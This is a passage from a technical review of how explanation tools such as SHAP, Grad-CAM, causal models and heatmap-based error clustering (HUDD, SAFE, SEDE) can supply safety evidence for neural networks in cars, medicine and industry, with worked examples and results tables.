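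Both results suggest that the network used the visible flaw in this image and not, for example, a mark on the film. Neither changed the risk figure, because the formula contains only probabilities, which come from the confusion matrix, and costs. The tools could have affected the figure indirectly if they had revealed a spurious signal, because engineers could then have collected images without that signal and measured new error rates.

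Di Francesco and colleagues also show the tools on only one image, which was classified correctly, although most of the cost of a cracked weld under automated inspection comes from missed cracks. Applying the tools to the two missed cracks and seven missed cases of porosity might have shown what these images had in common, such as low contrast, and suggested what to test next.

A plausible heatmap is also weak evidence of accuracy at another site. *WeldVGG* scored its heatmaps by removing the pixels they marked as most and least important and comparing the effects on the network's confidence. When its main network moved from RIAWELC to GDXray without retraining, macro-F1 fell from 99.9 to about 64 per cent, but the heatmap score rose slightly, from 0.204 to 0.228. For a second network, the heatmap score fell only from 0.272 to 0.239. The heatmaps identified the pixels that influenced the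 answers about as well as before, even though many more of the answers were wrong.

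## What kind of safety evidence an explanation tool can give

The heatmaps of the weld radiograph showed which pixels influenced one answer, but they gave the engineers nothing to enter in the risk formula. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) argue in *Output Type Before Quality* that such mismatches are predictable. They want engineers to ask first what type of output a tool gives, such as a ranked list or a diagram with arrows, and only then how accurate it is. Even a perfect ranked list cannot supply the chain of causes that some safety analyses need.

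*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review of explanation tools for self-driving vehicles based on 84 papers, uses SHAP as its main example. SHAP is the attribution method that Alstom's engineers criticised for railway use, and according to the review, it is the most frequent method in those papers.

### How SHAP divides a prediction

The game-theory formula behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which treats the input features as players who earned the prediction together. Let v(S) be the prediction when the model knows only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature *i* among *n* features is

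φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain *i*. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when the model learns feature *i* after those in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average contribution over all orders.

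Suppose a model predicts how far a car will stray from its path, using two features, glare and speed:

| Features the model knows | Predicted deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 2 m |
| Glare only | 6 m |
| Speed only | 4 m |
| Both | 12 m |

Glare adds 4 metres if it comes first (6 − 2) and 8 metres if it comes second (12 − 4), so its Shapley value is the average, 6 metres. Speed adds 2 or 6 metres, so its value is 4 metres. The two values sum to the 10-metre difference between the prediction with no features and the prediction with both.

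The same example can use image contrast in place of speed. An engineer would want to know that glare lowers contrast and that low contrast causes the car to make errors, but SHAP returns only one number for glare and one for contrast. If the model uses only contrast, and glare and contrast always change together, glare may get half the credit or none, depending on the version of SHAP.

### Pearl's three levels

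Priyadershi and colleagues base their argument on a hierarchy by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three kinds of question:

1. Association concerns what goes together. How often does the detector miss a pedestrian in images with glare?
2. Intervention concerns the effect of a change. How often would it miss a pedestrian if someone added glare to the images? Pearl writes this as P(miss | do(glare)).
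3. A counterfactual concerns one past case. The detector missed this pedestrian in glare, so would it have found her without it?

Data about associations cannot answer the other two kinds of question without further assumptions. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians in crowded streets and 1 per cent in quiet ones, whatever the light. Low sun often coincides with the evening rush, so 80 per cent of the images with glare show crowded streets, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The miss rates are then

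- with glare, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 per cent;
- without glare, 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 per cent.

An engineer who saw only these two rates would blame sun glare, although adding glare to an image would change nothing. Crowding is a confounder, a factor associated with both the suspected cause and the effect.

A structural causal model can answer all three kinds of question, provided that it is correct. It consists of a directed graph, which states which variables cause which, and an equation for each effect. For the car and the glare, it might be

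contrast = 1 − 0.6 × glare + u,
deviation = 10 × (1 − contrast),

where glare runs from 0 to 1, *u* stands for everything else that affects the contrast, and the deviation is in metres. To intervene, the engineer replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value. Raising glare from 0 to 0.5 lowers the contrast from 1 to 0.7 when *u* is zero, and the car strays 3 metres.

To compute a counterfactual, the engineer first works out *u* for the case in question. In a clip with glare of 0.5 and contrast of 0.6, *u* must be −0.1, and the deviation is 4 metres. Without glare but with the same *u*, the contrast would have been 0.9 and the deviation 1 metre, so glare accounts for 3 of the 4 metres.

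Despite their name, the counterfactual explanations described earlier are weaker than this, because the changed input may be one that could not occur in the real world.

### Nineteen criteria and six methods

Priyadershi and colleagues searched AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 for clauses that explicitly or implicitly call for explanatory evidence. They turned these clauses into 19 criteria for a tool's output. One criterion, derived mainly from the cause-and-effect chain in ISO/PAS 8800, is that the output contains a directed path from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour.

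A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies a criterion, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it cannot. A structural causal model gets 2 on the directed path criterion because its graph consists of arrows. A counterfactual explanation gets 1 because it shows one path at a time, and SHAP gets 0 because its output is a list, which has no arrows. The scores don't measure the quality of the output, so a causal model with wrong arrows would also get 2.

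Two of the six methods, causal tracing and language traces, are new here. Causal tracing follows an observed effect back towards its causes. Some driving models produce language traces along with their planned path. Each trace is a short statement of an action, a target and a reason.

| Method | Satisfied | Partly satisfied | Failed | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
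| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Language trace | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

The totals matter less than the scores at each of seven stages of work. Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain, the size of the effect, control of confounders, and a list of triggering conditions. A structural causal model satisfies all four and gets 8 points out of 8. The best method that is not causal, the counterfactual explanation, gets 3. The gap is

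(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5 per cent.

Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary at any stage where this gap is at least 30 per cent. Data management and incident investigation also qualify, each with a gap of 50 per cent. At the other four stages (safety requirements, model development, verification and runtime monitoring) causal methods have no lead. SHAP is admissible for safety requirements and verification, and Grad-CAM for verification only.

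### How far the scores can be trusted

The researchers scored the methods themselves. They plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring blind, and promise to downgrade any verdict the raters contest. All four researchers work for NVIDIA, which sells computers for self-driving cars, and their pilot uses NVIDIA's driving model and clips. The verdicts do not obviously favor the company, since the language traces its model produces did worse than causal models at the three decisive stages.

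All three verdicts stay the same if any single score changes by one point. This is a mild test, because a reviewer who reads the standards differently would change several scores at once. If the causal model scores two points lower, the gap falls to 25 per cent at incident investigation and 17 per cent at data management, both below the threshold. At hazard identification, the gap falls below the threshold only if the causal model scores three points lower.

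The most important choice is how to read the word "cause". Priyadershi and colleagues take it in Pearl's sense, in which a causal claim is a prediction about what an intervention would do. Engineers often use it more loosely to mean a well-reasoned account, as in the "cause" column of a failure mode and effects analysis. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that other readings would give criteria less tied to one method. They also describe five of the criteria, including effect size and control of confounders, as their own formalisation of what the clauses imply. A structural causal model is almost certain to meet a criterion that requires a directed causal path.

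Their reading has some support in ISO/PAS 8800, which lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. But these are options, and the same document recommends fault trees and other conventional methods for the safety analysis. In Siemens's rover analysis, experts drew a directed chain from a backlit pedestrian to a collision without any explanation tool. A tool may only have to support one link in such a chain, for instance by showing that the network relies on contrast. Causal explanation tools are therefore necessary for hazard identification only if the tool has to supply the whole chain.

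The argument about SHAP is sounder. An engineer could define v(S) as the prediction after an intervention, and the Shapley values would then divide the effect of that intervention among the inputs. But the engineer would need a causal model first, and the output would still be a list of values that doesn't show which variables cause which.

### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

Priyadershi and colleagues tried three of the six methods on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and produces a planned path and a language trace. They used 1,996 real driving clips and versions of each clip disturbed by brightness, darkness, image noise, fog, motion blur, rain or a partly covered sensor, at several severities. Including the originals, this gave 40 rows of data per clip, or 79,840 in total.

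| Analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Causal model fitted to the data | Links 3 of 7 disturbance types to deviations from the path |
| Plain comparison of clean and disturbed clips | Shows an effect for all 7 types |
| SHAP | Active disturbance among the top five features in 52.9% of matched silent failures |
| Learned diagnosis of the root cause | Correct in 30.4% of cases, against 30.8% for always naming the most common cause |

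The causal model came from algorithms that search the data for dependencies and draw an arrow only if the statistical evidence passes a threshold. At the strict threshold of 0.01, brightness, darkness and noise were connected to the deviation in all ten random splits of the clips. Relaxing the threshold to 0.05 added fog. Motion blur, rain and the covered sensor were still excluded at 0.10, although the plain comparison showed that they had effects. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute this to the statistical test, which performs poorly with small effects and with columns that are at least 92 per cent zeros. An engineer who took the graph as a complete list of triggering conditions would have omitted rain.

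The plain comparison is an experiment, although Priyadershi and colleagues describe it as a correlational screen. They added the disturbances themselves to the same clips, so crowding or time of day cannot explain the difference between the clean and disturbed versions. The comparison therefore measures the effect of an intervention, which is Pearl's second level. The stuck bits in the battery study were also interventions. For conditions that engineers can add to an image, a simple experiment may therefore provide better causal evidence than a fitted causal model. However, it does not show the steps between the rain and the deviation, and artificial rain may differ from real rain.

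A silent failure here means that the end of the path moved by more than a metre while the language trace stayed the same. The SHAP result is hard to interpret. SHAP ranked the active disturbance in the top five about half the time, which is useful if the list is long, but a random ordering of ten features would do as well. The model that SHAP explained was also weak, and accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in deviation on clips outside its training data.

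In one silent failure, the car was approaching a stop signal slowly in an artificially brightened scene, and its path deviated by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth, behind features that mostly described the shape of the path. The causal model could identify brightness only because the clip's metadata recorded it, and its anomaly signal flagged a downstream symptom. The trace never changes in a silent failure, by definition, so a fairer test of the traces is the quarter of disturbed clips with the largest deviations. The trace changed in 48.4 per cent of those clips, so a monitor that used only the traces would have missed more than half of them.

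The pilot also checked that each method produced the type of output its score required, but that check could hardly fail, because SHAP always returns a list. Priyadershi and colleagues call it a sanity check. Their evidence supports the claim that tools differ in what they can show in principle, but not the claim that today's causal models find more hazards than simpler methods. The chance-level diagnosis is a warning for incident investigation, where the cause is not in the metadata.

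### Causal explanations from a simulator

Engineers can also get a causal model without fitting a graph to data if they can change the scene in a simulator. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car whose neural network steers it round obstacles. Each obstacle is a variable with two values, present or removed, and each intervention is a new simulator run.

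An explanation of a crash can be sufficient or necessary. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash. Neither may contain a superfluous obstacle. In one example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 reproduce the crash by themselves, and so do 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain, but removing 1 and 3 together does.

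An incident investigation team that wants more test scenes with the same failure needs a sufficient explanation, while a team that wants to prevent the failure needs a necessary one. Both kinds of explanation treat the network as a black box, so they identify the circumstances that led to the crash but not the weakness in the network that made those circumstances dangerous.

### Explanations as supporting evidence in a safety case

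Other researchers give explanation tools a smaller role, using their output alongside tests and expert review to support one claim in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects evidence with a claim. On this view, a ranked list can be good evidence if the claim is modest enough.

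The most detailed example concerns patients on mechanical ventilators. Removing the breathing tube too early may force doctors to put it back urgently, and leaving it in too long raises the risk of pneumonia. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, trained a neural network on hospital records to predict whether a patient would be ready to have the tube removed within the next hour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.92 and logistic regression, which is easier to interpret, scored 0.83. They chose the network and used three explanation tools to support the safety argument.

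The first tool traced an error back to the training data. Jia and colleagues were unsure whether to include patients who had needed the tube again within 48 hours, so they trained one network with these patients and one without. They picked a test patient whom the first network wrongly judged ready and the second did not. For each training case *z*, they then calculated its influence on the error for that patient:

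influence = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z).

Here *L* is the error measure used in training, ∇ is its gradient with respect to the weights, and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives. The result estimates how the error on the test patient would change if case *z* counted slightly more in training. Three of the 15 most harmful cases were patients whose tube removal had failed, and more of the influential cases from this group were harmful than helpful. Jia and colleagues therefore left the whole group out. The explanation tool thus led to a concrete change in the model, though the change rests on one test patient. It also means the model no longer trains on the kind of patient for whom a wrong "ready" has the worst consequences.

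The second tool, an attribution method called DeepLIFT, ranked the features by their average influence. Sedation level came first, followed by the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians agreed with this order, and it was consistent with a published checklist. An association is enough to support the claim made here, that the network relies on medically sensible factors. The check would expose a network that relied on ethnicity, but an average over all patients can hide a strange dependence in a small group.

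The third tool generated counterfactual explanations for a 78-year-old patient whom the network had classified as not ready to come off the ventilator. At least five features had to change before the output became "ready". Jia and colleagues read this as a sign of robustness, though they accept that one patient cannot establish it. In all three examples, one of the changes was a successful breathing trial. A doctor cannot choose the result of a trial, so the examples describe a patient who would be ready but don't show how to get this patient ready.

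They put the three results into a partial safety case and left the claims about data quality and correct software for others to develop. They concluded that explanation tools are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves", and that a hospital would often need clinical trials before using the network.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for the part of a safety case that justifies an explanation. Its top claim is that the model is interpretable enough for its context. Engineers must support this claim by showing that the method gives the right kind of information and is faithful to the model, that the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, and that they can understand its format. Ward and Habli also warn that tools applied after training do not capture causal relationships.

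Ward and Habli apply the template to DeepMind's system for eye disease, which has two neural networks. The first turns a retinal scan into a map of tissue types, and the second uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians see the map, which resembles a step in their own work. They cannot read either network, but they can tell whether the map is wrong or the diagnosis does not fit it, and so which network is at fault. For this purpose, splitting the system worked better than explaining its networks would have, because clinicians see the same map the second network uses, not an approximation of it. Ward and Habli worked from DeepMind's published description and did not test the template with clinicians.

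These two papers conflict less with the scoring than they appear to. Jia and colleagues use attribution mainly to validate a finished model, and verification is one of the stages where Priyadershi and colleagues also accept SHAP. The disagreement is about finding hazards, where Priyadershi and colleagues allow other methods to screen for candidates, provided the results are not presented as the causal evidence.

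### SAFEXPLAIN: building explanation into development

SAFEXPLAIN was a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, with six partners under the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. It aimed to make deep learning certifiable in cars, trains and spacecraft. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* describes the project's approach as "explainability by design", meaning that developers plan for explanation from the start and use it throughout the model's lifecycle.

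Much of the safety in SAFEXPLAIN's demonstrations comes from the system around the model. According to insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), the AI in the project's main demonstrator influences decisions but does not make them alone. In the space version, a network estimates a satellite's position and orientation from camera images so that another spacecraft can dock with it, while separate software watches for sensor faults and drift. In its 2023 conference abstract, which the Autonomous University of Barcelona (UAB) hosts, the project promises ways to explain whether a prediction can be trusted. This aim is narrower than explaining what caused the prediction, and it suits runtime monitoring, where Priyadershi and colleagues found no advantage for causal methods in their scoring.

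AIKO, the partner company that led the space case, reports in *SAFEXPLAIN* that a live demonstration included sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate changes to the model, and that the diagnostics detected all of them. This is the company's account of its own demonstration, and the team chose the anomalies. It shows that the monitors recognise planned faults, but AIKO gives no false alarm rate and no results for unplanned faults.

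The project's work on hazards was more conventional. Another partner, exida Development, catalogued driving scenarios and the conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour in them, and released the catalogue separately as *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025).

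## Experiments that group a network's errors by cause

Experts can list only the triggering conditions they have thought of. A network's errors on test images may reveal conditions that nobody predicted, but there can be too many errors to review reliably by hand. In one large test, a gaze detector that was 96 per cent accurate misread more than 5,000 images. An engineer looking through that many may overlook a condition that accounts for only thirty of them.

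HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks) is an attempt to solve this problem with an explanation tool. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed it with IEE, a Luxembourg supplier of sensors that monitor drivers and passengers, and describe it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). HUDD compares the heatmaps of all the errors and groups similar ones, on the assumption that errors with similar heatmaps have a common cause.

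### How HUDD turns errors into clusters

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the network on labelled test images and keep the ones it gets wrong.
2. Compute a heatmap of each error for every layer of the network.
3. Measure the distance between each pair of heatmaps in the same layer.
4. Merge errors with similar heatmaps into clusters, separately for each layer.
5. Keep the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.
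6. Show some images from each cluster to an engineer, who names what they have in common.

The attribution method in the second step is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the network's score for an answer, such as "the driver is looking top left", and passes this score back layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

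Rᵢ = Σₗ (zᵢₗ / Σₕ zₕₗ) × Rₗ, where zᵢₗ = aᵢ × wᵢₗ⁺.

Here *Rₗ* is the relevance of neuron *l* in the upper layer, *aᵢ* is the activation (output strength) of neuron *i* in the lower layer, and *wᵢₗ⁺* is the weight between them, with negative weights counted as zero. The sum over *h* covers all the lower neurons that feed *l*.

Suppose the score is 10, and LRP has already assigned 6 of it to neuron P and 4 to neuron Q. Two neurons feed P and Q, A with an activation of 2 and B with an activation of 1.

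| Connection | Activation × weight | Share of the upper neuron's relevance | Relevance passed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to P | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2/3 of 6 | 4 |
| B to P | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1/3 of 6 | 2 |
| A to Q | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 3/4 of 4 | 3 |
| B to Q | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1/4 of 4 | 1 |

A's relevance is 4 + 3 = 7 and B's is 2 + 1 = 3. The total is still 10, so the rule divides the score without adding or losing any of it.

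Fahmy and colleagues chose LRP because it scores the neurons in the inner layers as well as the pixels. Inner layers respond to more abstract features and may not respond to irrelevant details such as the background.

HUDD rescales the scores in each layer to between 0 and 1. If relevance in this layer ranges from 0 to 10 over all the errors, the heatmap in the example becomes (0.7, 0.3). Its distance from a second error's heatmap, (0.6, 0.4), is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14, and its distance from a third error's heatmap, (0.1, 0.9), is √(0.6² + 0.6²) = 0.85, so HUDD would group the first two errors. Real heatmaps are far larger, with 43,264 values for one layer of AlexNet, the design that five of the six tested networks follow.

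The clustering program starts with every error in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. HUDD then picks the number of clusters beyond which further splitting would barely reduce that spread. It does this for every layer and compares the results. The comparison is rough because distances tend to grow with the number of values in a heatmap. It may therefore favour small layers even where their clusters match the causes no better.

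For the gaze detector, which sorts images of eyes into eight directions, the clusters suggested several problems. In some clusters, the pupil was barely visible because the eye was closed or the head was turned away. In others, the gaze was close to the boundary between two directions. One cluster contained eyes that looked straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. More training images can help with gazes near a boundary, but retraining can't correct the errors on straight-ahead gazes unless the developers add a class for them.

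### Results on six networks

Four of the networks learned from simulated images and analysed a driver's eyes or face. The other two learned from photographs, one to recognise traffic signs and the other to detect whether a person was wearing glasses. For retraining, HUDD picked new images that resembled the clusters, and the researchers compared this with labelling the same number of randomly chosen new images.

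| Network | Errors | Clusters | Original accuracy | Retrained, best random selection | Retrained, HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Drowsiness (eyes open or closed) | 506 | 14 | 88.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 44.1% | 66.7% | 68.1% |
| Facial landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 45.0% | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| Glasses | 838 | 14 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
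| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.7% | 92.7% | 93.0% |

An engineer who views five images per cluster would see 80 of the 5,371 gaze errors, or 1.5 per cent. For the landmark network, where HUDD ran separately for seven parts of the face, the engineer would see 23 per cent of the errors. Fahmy and colleagues calculated these percentages but did not time anyone viewing the images.

To check whether the clusters matched real causes, the researchers used the simulator's records of how it had produced each image. Before the test, they listed parameter values at which they expected errors, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two classes or a head turned fully to one side. They counted a cluster as explained if the variance of one of these parameters within the cluster was at most half its variance among all the errors, and its average in the cluster was close to a listed value. They could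 explain 13 of 15 gaze clusters, 8 of 14 drowsiness clusters and 15 of 17 head pose clusters. (The paper gives the number of gaze clusters as 16 in one place and 15 in another.) They left out the landmark network because they could not list the likely causes of its errors in advance.

The unexplained clusters are more interesting for hazard analysis. The two from the head pose network showed faces with visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images and stood out in the grey test images. Some of the drowsiness clusters showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator's settings did not control. Neither the teeth nor the eye shape was on the list. If real drivers with such eyes caused the same errors, the monitor would protect them less well than other drivers. This unequal risk would be like the one described for workers at the metal press.

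These two findings are the best evidence that clustering can reveal a hazard the experts missed, but they are based on visual inspection. The researchers did not render the same faces with closed mouths to see whether the errors disappeared. A feature shared by all the errors in a cluster may also be common among images the network gets right, in which case it does not explain the errors.

Retraining on images selected by HUDD improved accuracy only slightly more than retraining on randomly chosen images. The headline gain of 30 points came from the landmark network, which improved by almost 29 points with random images. Across the six networks, HUDD beat the better random method by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Even this may overstate its advantage, because HUDD selected new images for their resemblance to errors in the test set, and the researchers then measured accuracy on the same test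 set.

### SAFE: the same idea without heatmaps

LRP requires access to the network's internals, and manufacturers often buy networks they cannot modify. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) therefore dropped the heatmaps in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*. Their method, SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), uses the network under test only to identify the images it gets wrong. A second network, which other developers had trained on a large general collection of photographs, converts each of these images into 512 numbers describing its visual features. SAFE reduces these to 256 numbers, then looks for regions where many images lie close together and sets isolated images aside as noise.

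Attaoui and colleagues compared SAFE with HUDD on the three networks that had lists of likely causes. They counted the clusters that matched a listed cause and the listed causes that matched at least one cluster.

| Network | Clusters explained, HUDD | Clusters explained, SAFE | Listed causes found, HUDD | Listed causes found, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 86% | 86% | 71% | 92% |
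| Drowsiness | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head pose | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The figures for SAFE are medians of ten runs with newly trained networks, while HUDD ran only once because its distance calculations took too long. SAFE found more of the listed causes in all three cases. Its score of 64 per cent for drowsiness is less serious than it looks, because the causes it missed were gaze angles, which have little to do with whether an eye is open.

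SAFE's treatment of isolated images is a drawback for safety work. In a worked example with the head pose network, SAFE required at least nine images close together to form the core of a cluster. A dangerous condition that appeared in only four test images would probably have been missing from the results. On the photographs of people with and without glasses, SAFE typically found only two clusters among about 820 errors, where HUDD had found 14. The photographs have no simulator records, so the researchers could not check which number was closer to the truth.

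Attaoui and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise the cause from a few images. They showed clusters to 19 doctoral students, who chose from a list of possible causes that included "none of the above". The students identified the right cause in 89 per cent of cases with five images, 84 per cent with ten and 74 per cent with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but the results give no reason to show more than five images. Choosing from a list is much easier than naming an unfamiliar cause, so the test is stronger evidence that five images are enough than that people can name the cause unaided.

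### Do heatmaps beat plain image features?

The researchers based the lists of likely causes on their own expectations, so a match with a list was only moderate evidence. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) reports a stricter test, in which the researchers planted the causes themselves. They took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them so that it failed, for example by darkening them or drawing a mask over the driver's mouth. The six networks detected gaze, drowsiness, head pose, unattended children and the positions of other cars, or predicted a steering angle. Each network had between four and eight kinds of alteration, for a total of 29 planted causes.

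The researchers then tried 99 pipelines, each of which combined a way of describing the images with a clustering algorithm and, in most cases, a way of compressing the descriptions. They used two measures:

- Purity is the share of images in a cluster that have the cluster's most common cause.
- Coverage is the share of planted causes that have a cluster of their own, in which at least 90 per cent of the images have that cause.

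Pipelines that described images with general visual features had a median purity of 80 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those that used heatmaps or autoencoders (networks that learn to compress images). These figures exclude pipelines that trained the feature network further on each task, which did even worse. The pipeline that Attaoui and colleagues recommend, which uses general features, reached 94 per cent purity and found 28 of the 29 causes.

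The choice of planted causes put heatmaps at a disadvantage. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output, but 24 of the 29 planted causes were blur, darkness, noise or incorrect scaling, which affect the whole image. If one blurred face has a shadow over the mouth and another has a shadow over the eyes, their heatmaps may differ even though blur caused both errors.

The clustering algorithm also matters. On the gaze, drowsiness and head pose networks, HUDD's heatmaps clustered with the best algorithm reached 99 per cent purity and 96 per cent coverage, while the recommended pipeline reached 100 per cent on both. No heatmap pipeline averaged more than about 70 per cent purity across all six networks, so heatmaps apparently did much worse on the other three.

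For errors that the same three networks made on unaltered images, the best heatmap pipeline produced purer clusters than the recommended pipeline, at 92 per cent compared with 87 per cent. However, it found only 91 per cent of the listed causes, while the recommended pipeline found them all. Attaoui and colleagues prefer the recommended pipeline because missing a cause is worse in safety work than having some images in the wrong cluster. This is sensible, since an engineer can still recognise a cluster's common feature when one image in eight does not belong, but cannot name a cause that has no cluster.

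On this evidence, heatmaps group errors no better than plain image features, which are easier to obtain. But the planted and listed causes were all visible properties of the image, which favours any method that sorts images by appearance. No experiment tested a network that relied on a small spurious signal, such as a mark in one corner, in scenes that otherwise looked different. Heatmaps might group those errors better than general visual features would.

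Rare causes were harder for every pipeline to find. Attaoui and colleagues repeated the test with causes of varying frequency and called a cause infrequent if it accounted for less than 18 per cent of the errors. The recommended pipeline found all the frequent causes but only 85 per cent of the infrequent ones, and no pipeline did well with causes below 5 per cent. A rare but dangerous condition could easily account for less than 5 per cent of the errors in a real test set.

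Finding more causes also takes more inspection. The recommended pipeline found 28 of the 29 causes but spread them over 174 clusters, or about six per cause. Attaoui and colleagues estimate that it saves 91 per cent of the work of viewing every image, but they count each cluster as one image because an engineer can watch it as a short animation. An engineer who viewed five images per cluster would see up to 870 of about 1,990 altered images, a saving of little more than half. A simpler algorithm produced only 19 clusters but missed 12 causes.

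The same Luxembourg research group wrote all of these papers, and some of the networks it tested came from its industrial partner. The networks are mostly small classifiers of older designs, and the group tested them in isolation rather than inside a working vehicle. An engineer would want another team to repeat the comparison on a current perception system before relying on the ranking of methods.

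### SEDE: stating the condition as ranges of numbers

An engineer who looks at five images may notice that the driver's head is turned but miss that the errors also depend on the angle of the light. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, address this with SEDE (Simulator-based Explanations for DNN failurEs). It starts with HUDD's clusters of real images and uses a simulator to describe each one in numbers:

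1. A search program generates simulated images that belong to the cluster but differ from each other as much as possible. Otherwise, all the images might share an irrelevant feature, such as blue eyes.
2. It generates further images that belong to the cluster and that the network gets wrong.
3. It generates similar images that the network gets right.
4. A rule-learning program compares the last two groups and finds ranges of simulator settings that separate them.

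The result might be that the gaze detector fails when the head is turned more than 60 degrees and the light comes from an angle above 45 degrees. The third step corrects a weakness of HUDD and SAFE, which examine only errors and so cannot distinguish a cause from a feature that is common in all images.

An engineer can also test SEDE's explanation by generating new images inside the stated ranges, counting the errors and comparing them with those on images just outside. Fahmy and colleagues tested networks for head pose and facial landmarks. They report that accuracy fell by up to 80 per cent in the ranges SEDE found, and that retraining on images from those ranges improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

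SEDE can describe only what the simulator can vary. The simulator behind the drowsiness images had no setting for eye shape, so SEDE could not have described the almond-shaped eyes in HUDD's clusters. SEDE also relies on HUDD to group errors by cause, so a cluster with mixed causes could lead to a misleading rule. Because the rule describes simulated images, engineers still have to check it with real drivers.

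### From a named cluster to a risk assessment

Once an engineer has named a cluster, the team can enter that name as a triggering condition in a conventional hazard analysis. The team then has to estimate how likely the condition is and how severe its consequences would be, and choose a countermeasure. In the table below, the first example follows Attaoui and colleagues. The second uses SEDE's example condition with illustrative entries.

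| | Bag in a child seat | Head turned, with light from a high angle |
|---|---|---|
| What the network gets wrong | Whether the seat is occupied | Where the driver is looking |
| Effect in the car | False alarm | No warning when the driver looks away |
| Likelihood of the condition | Possibly very common | Estimated from recordings of drivers |
| Severity | Low | High, because a collision may follow |
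| Countermeasures | Retrain on seats containing objects, or add a radar | Retrain on such images, or add a second camera |

The team should not use the size of a cluster as the likelihood, because developers often generate test images evenly over a range of settings, whereas drivers spend most of their time looking ahead. The size does not give the error rate either, because a cluster contains no correct answers. If a cluster has 40 errors, the error rate is 80 per cent when 50 test images meet the condition, but only 1 per cent when 4,000 do, in which case the condition may hardly matter.

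The share of driving time with a wrong output because of the condition is

P(condition) × P(error | condition).

If the head and light are in the critical range for 0.5 per cent of driving time and the error rate there is 80 per cent, the network makes errors in that range for 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.4 per cent of driving time, or about 14 seconds in every hour. Both factors are easier to estimate when the condition is stated in ranges, as in SEDE, because engineers can measure the angles in recordings of ordinary drivers and test the network on images from the same range.

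Harm also requires that the driver is inattentive and that something happens on the road. The team cannot multiply by the average share of inattentive driving, because a driver whose head is turned by 60 degrees is much more likely than average to be looking away from the road. The network would then fail mainly when its warning was most needed. The heatmaps and clusters contain no information about this dependence or about severity, which the team has to take from the vehicle's hazard analysis.

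After choosing a countermeasure, the team can test it on new images that meet the condition. If retraining reduces the error rate from 80 to 5 per cent, the 14 seconds an hour fall to less than one second. The team must also repeat the other tests, as it would after any retraining.

### Errors that never reach a cluster

All these methods start from failures that the developers already have. Clustering can make a rare condition in the test set easier to notice, but if no one in the test images wears a face mask, there will be no cluster of masked faces, however badly the network handles them. Developers are more likely to miss a failure this way when the training and test images come from the same simulator, because both will lack whatever the simulator cannot produce.

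SEDE generates new images, so it can extend the search a little, but only near known errors. A team still needs hazard workshops, scenario catalogues and road trials to find conditions outside the test set. It can then add images of those conditions to the test set and run the clustering again.

The methods also depend on correct labels. If annotators and the network both overlook the same pedestrian in low sun, the network's output counts as correct and the image never reaches the clustering program.

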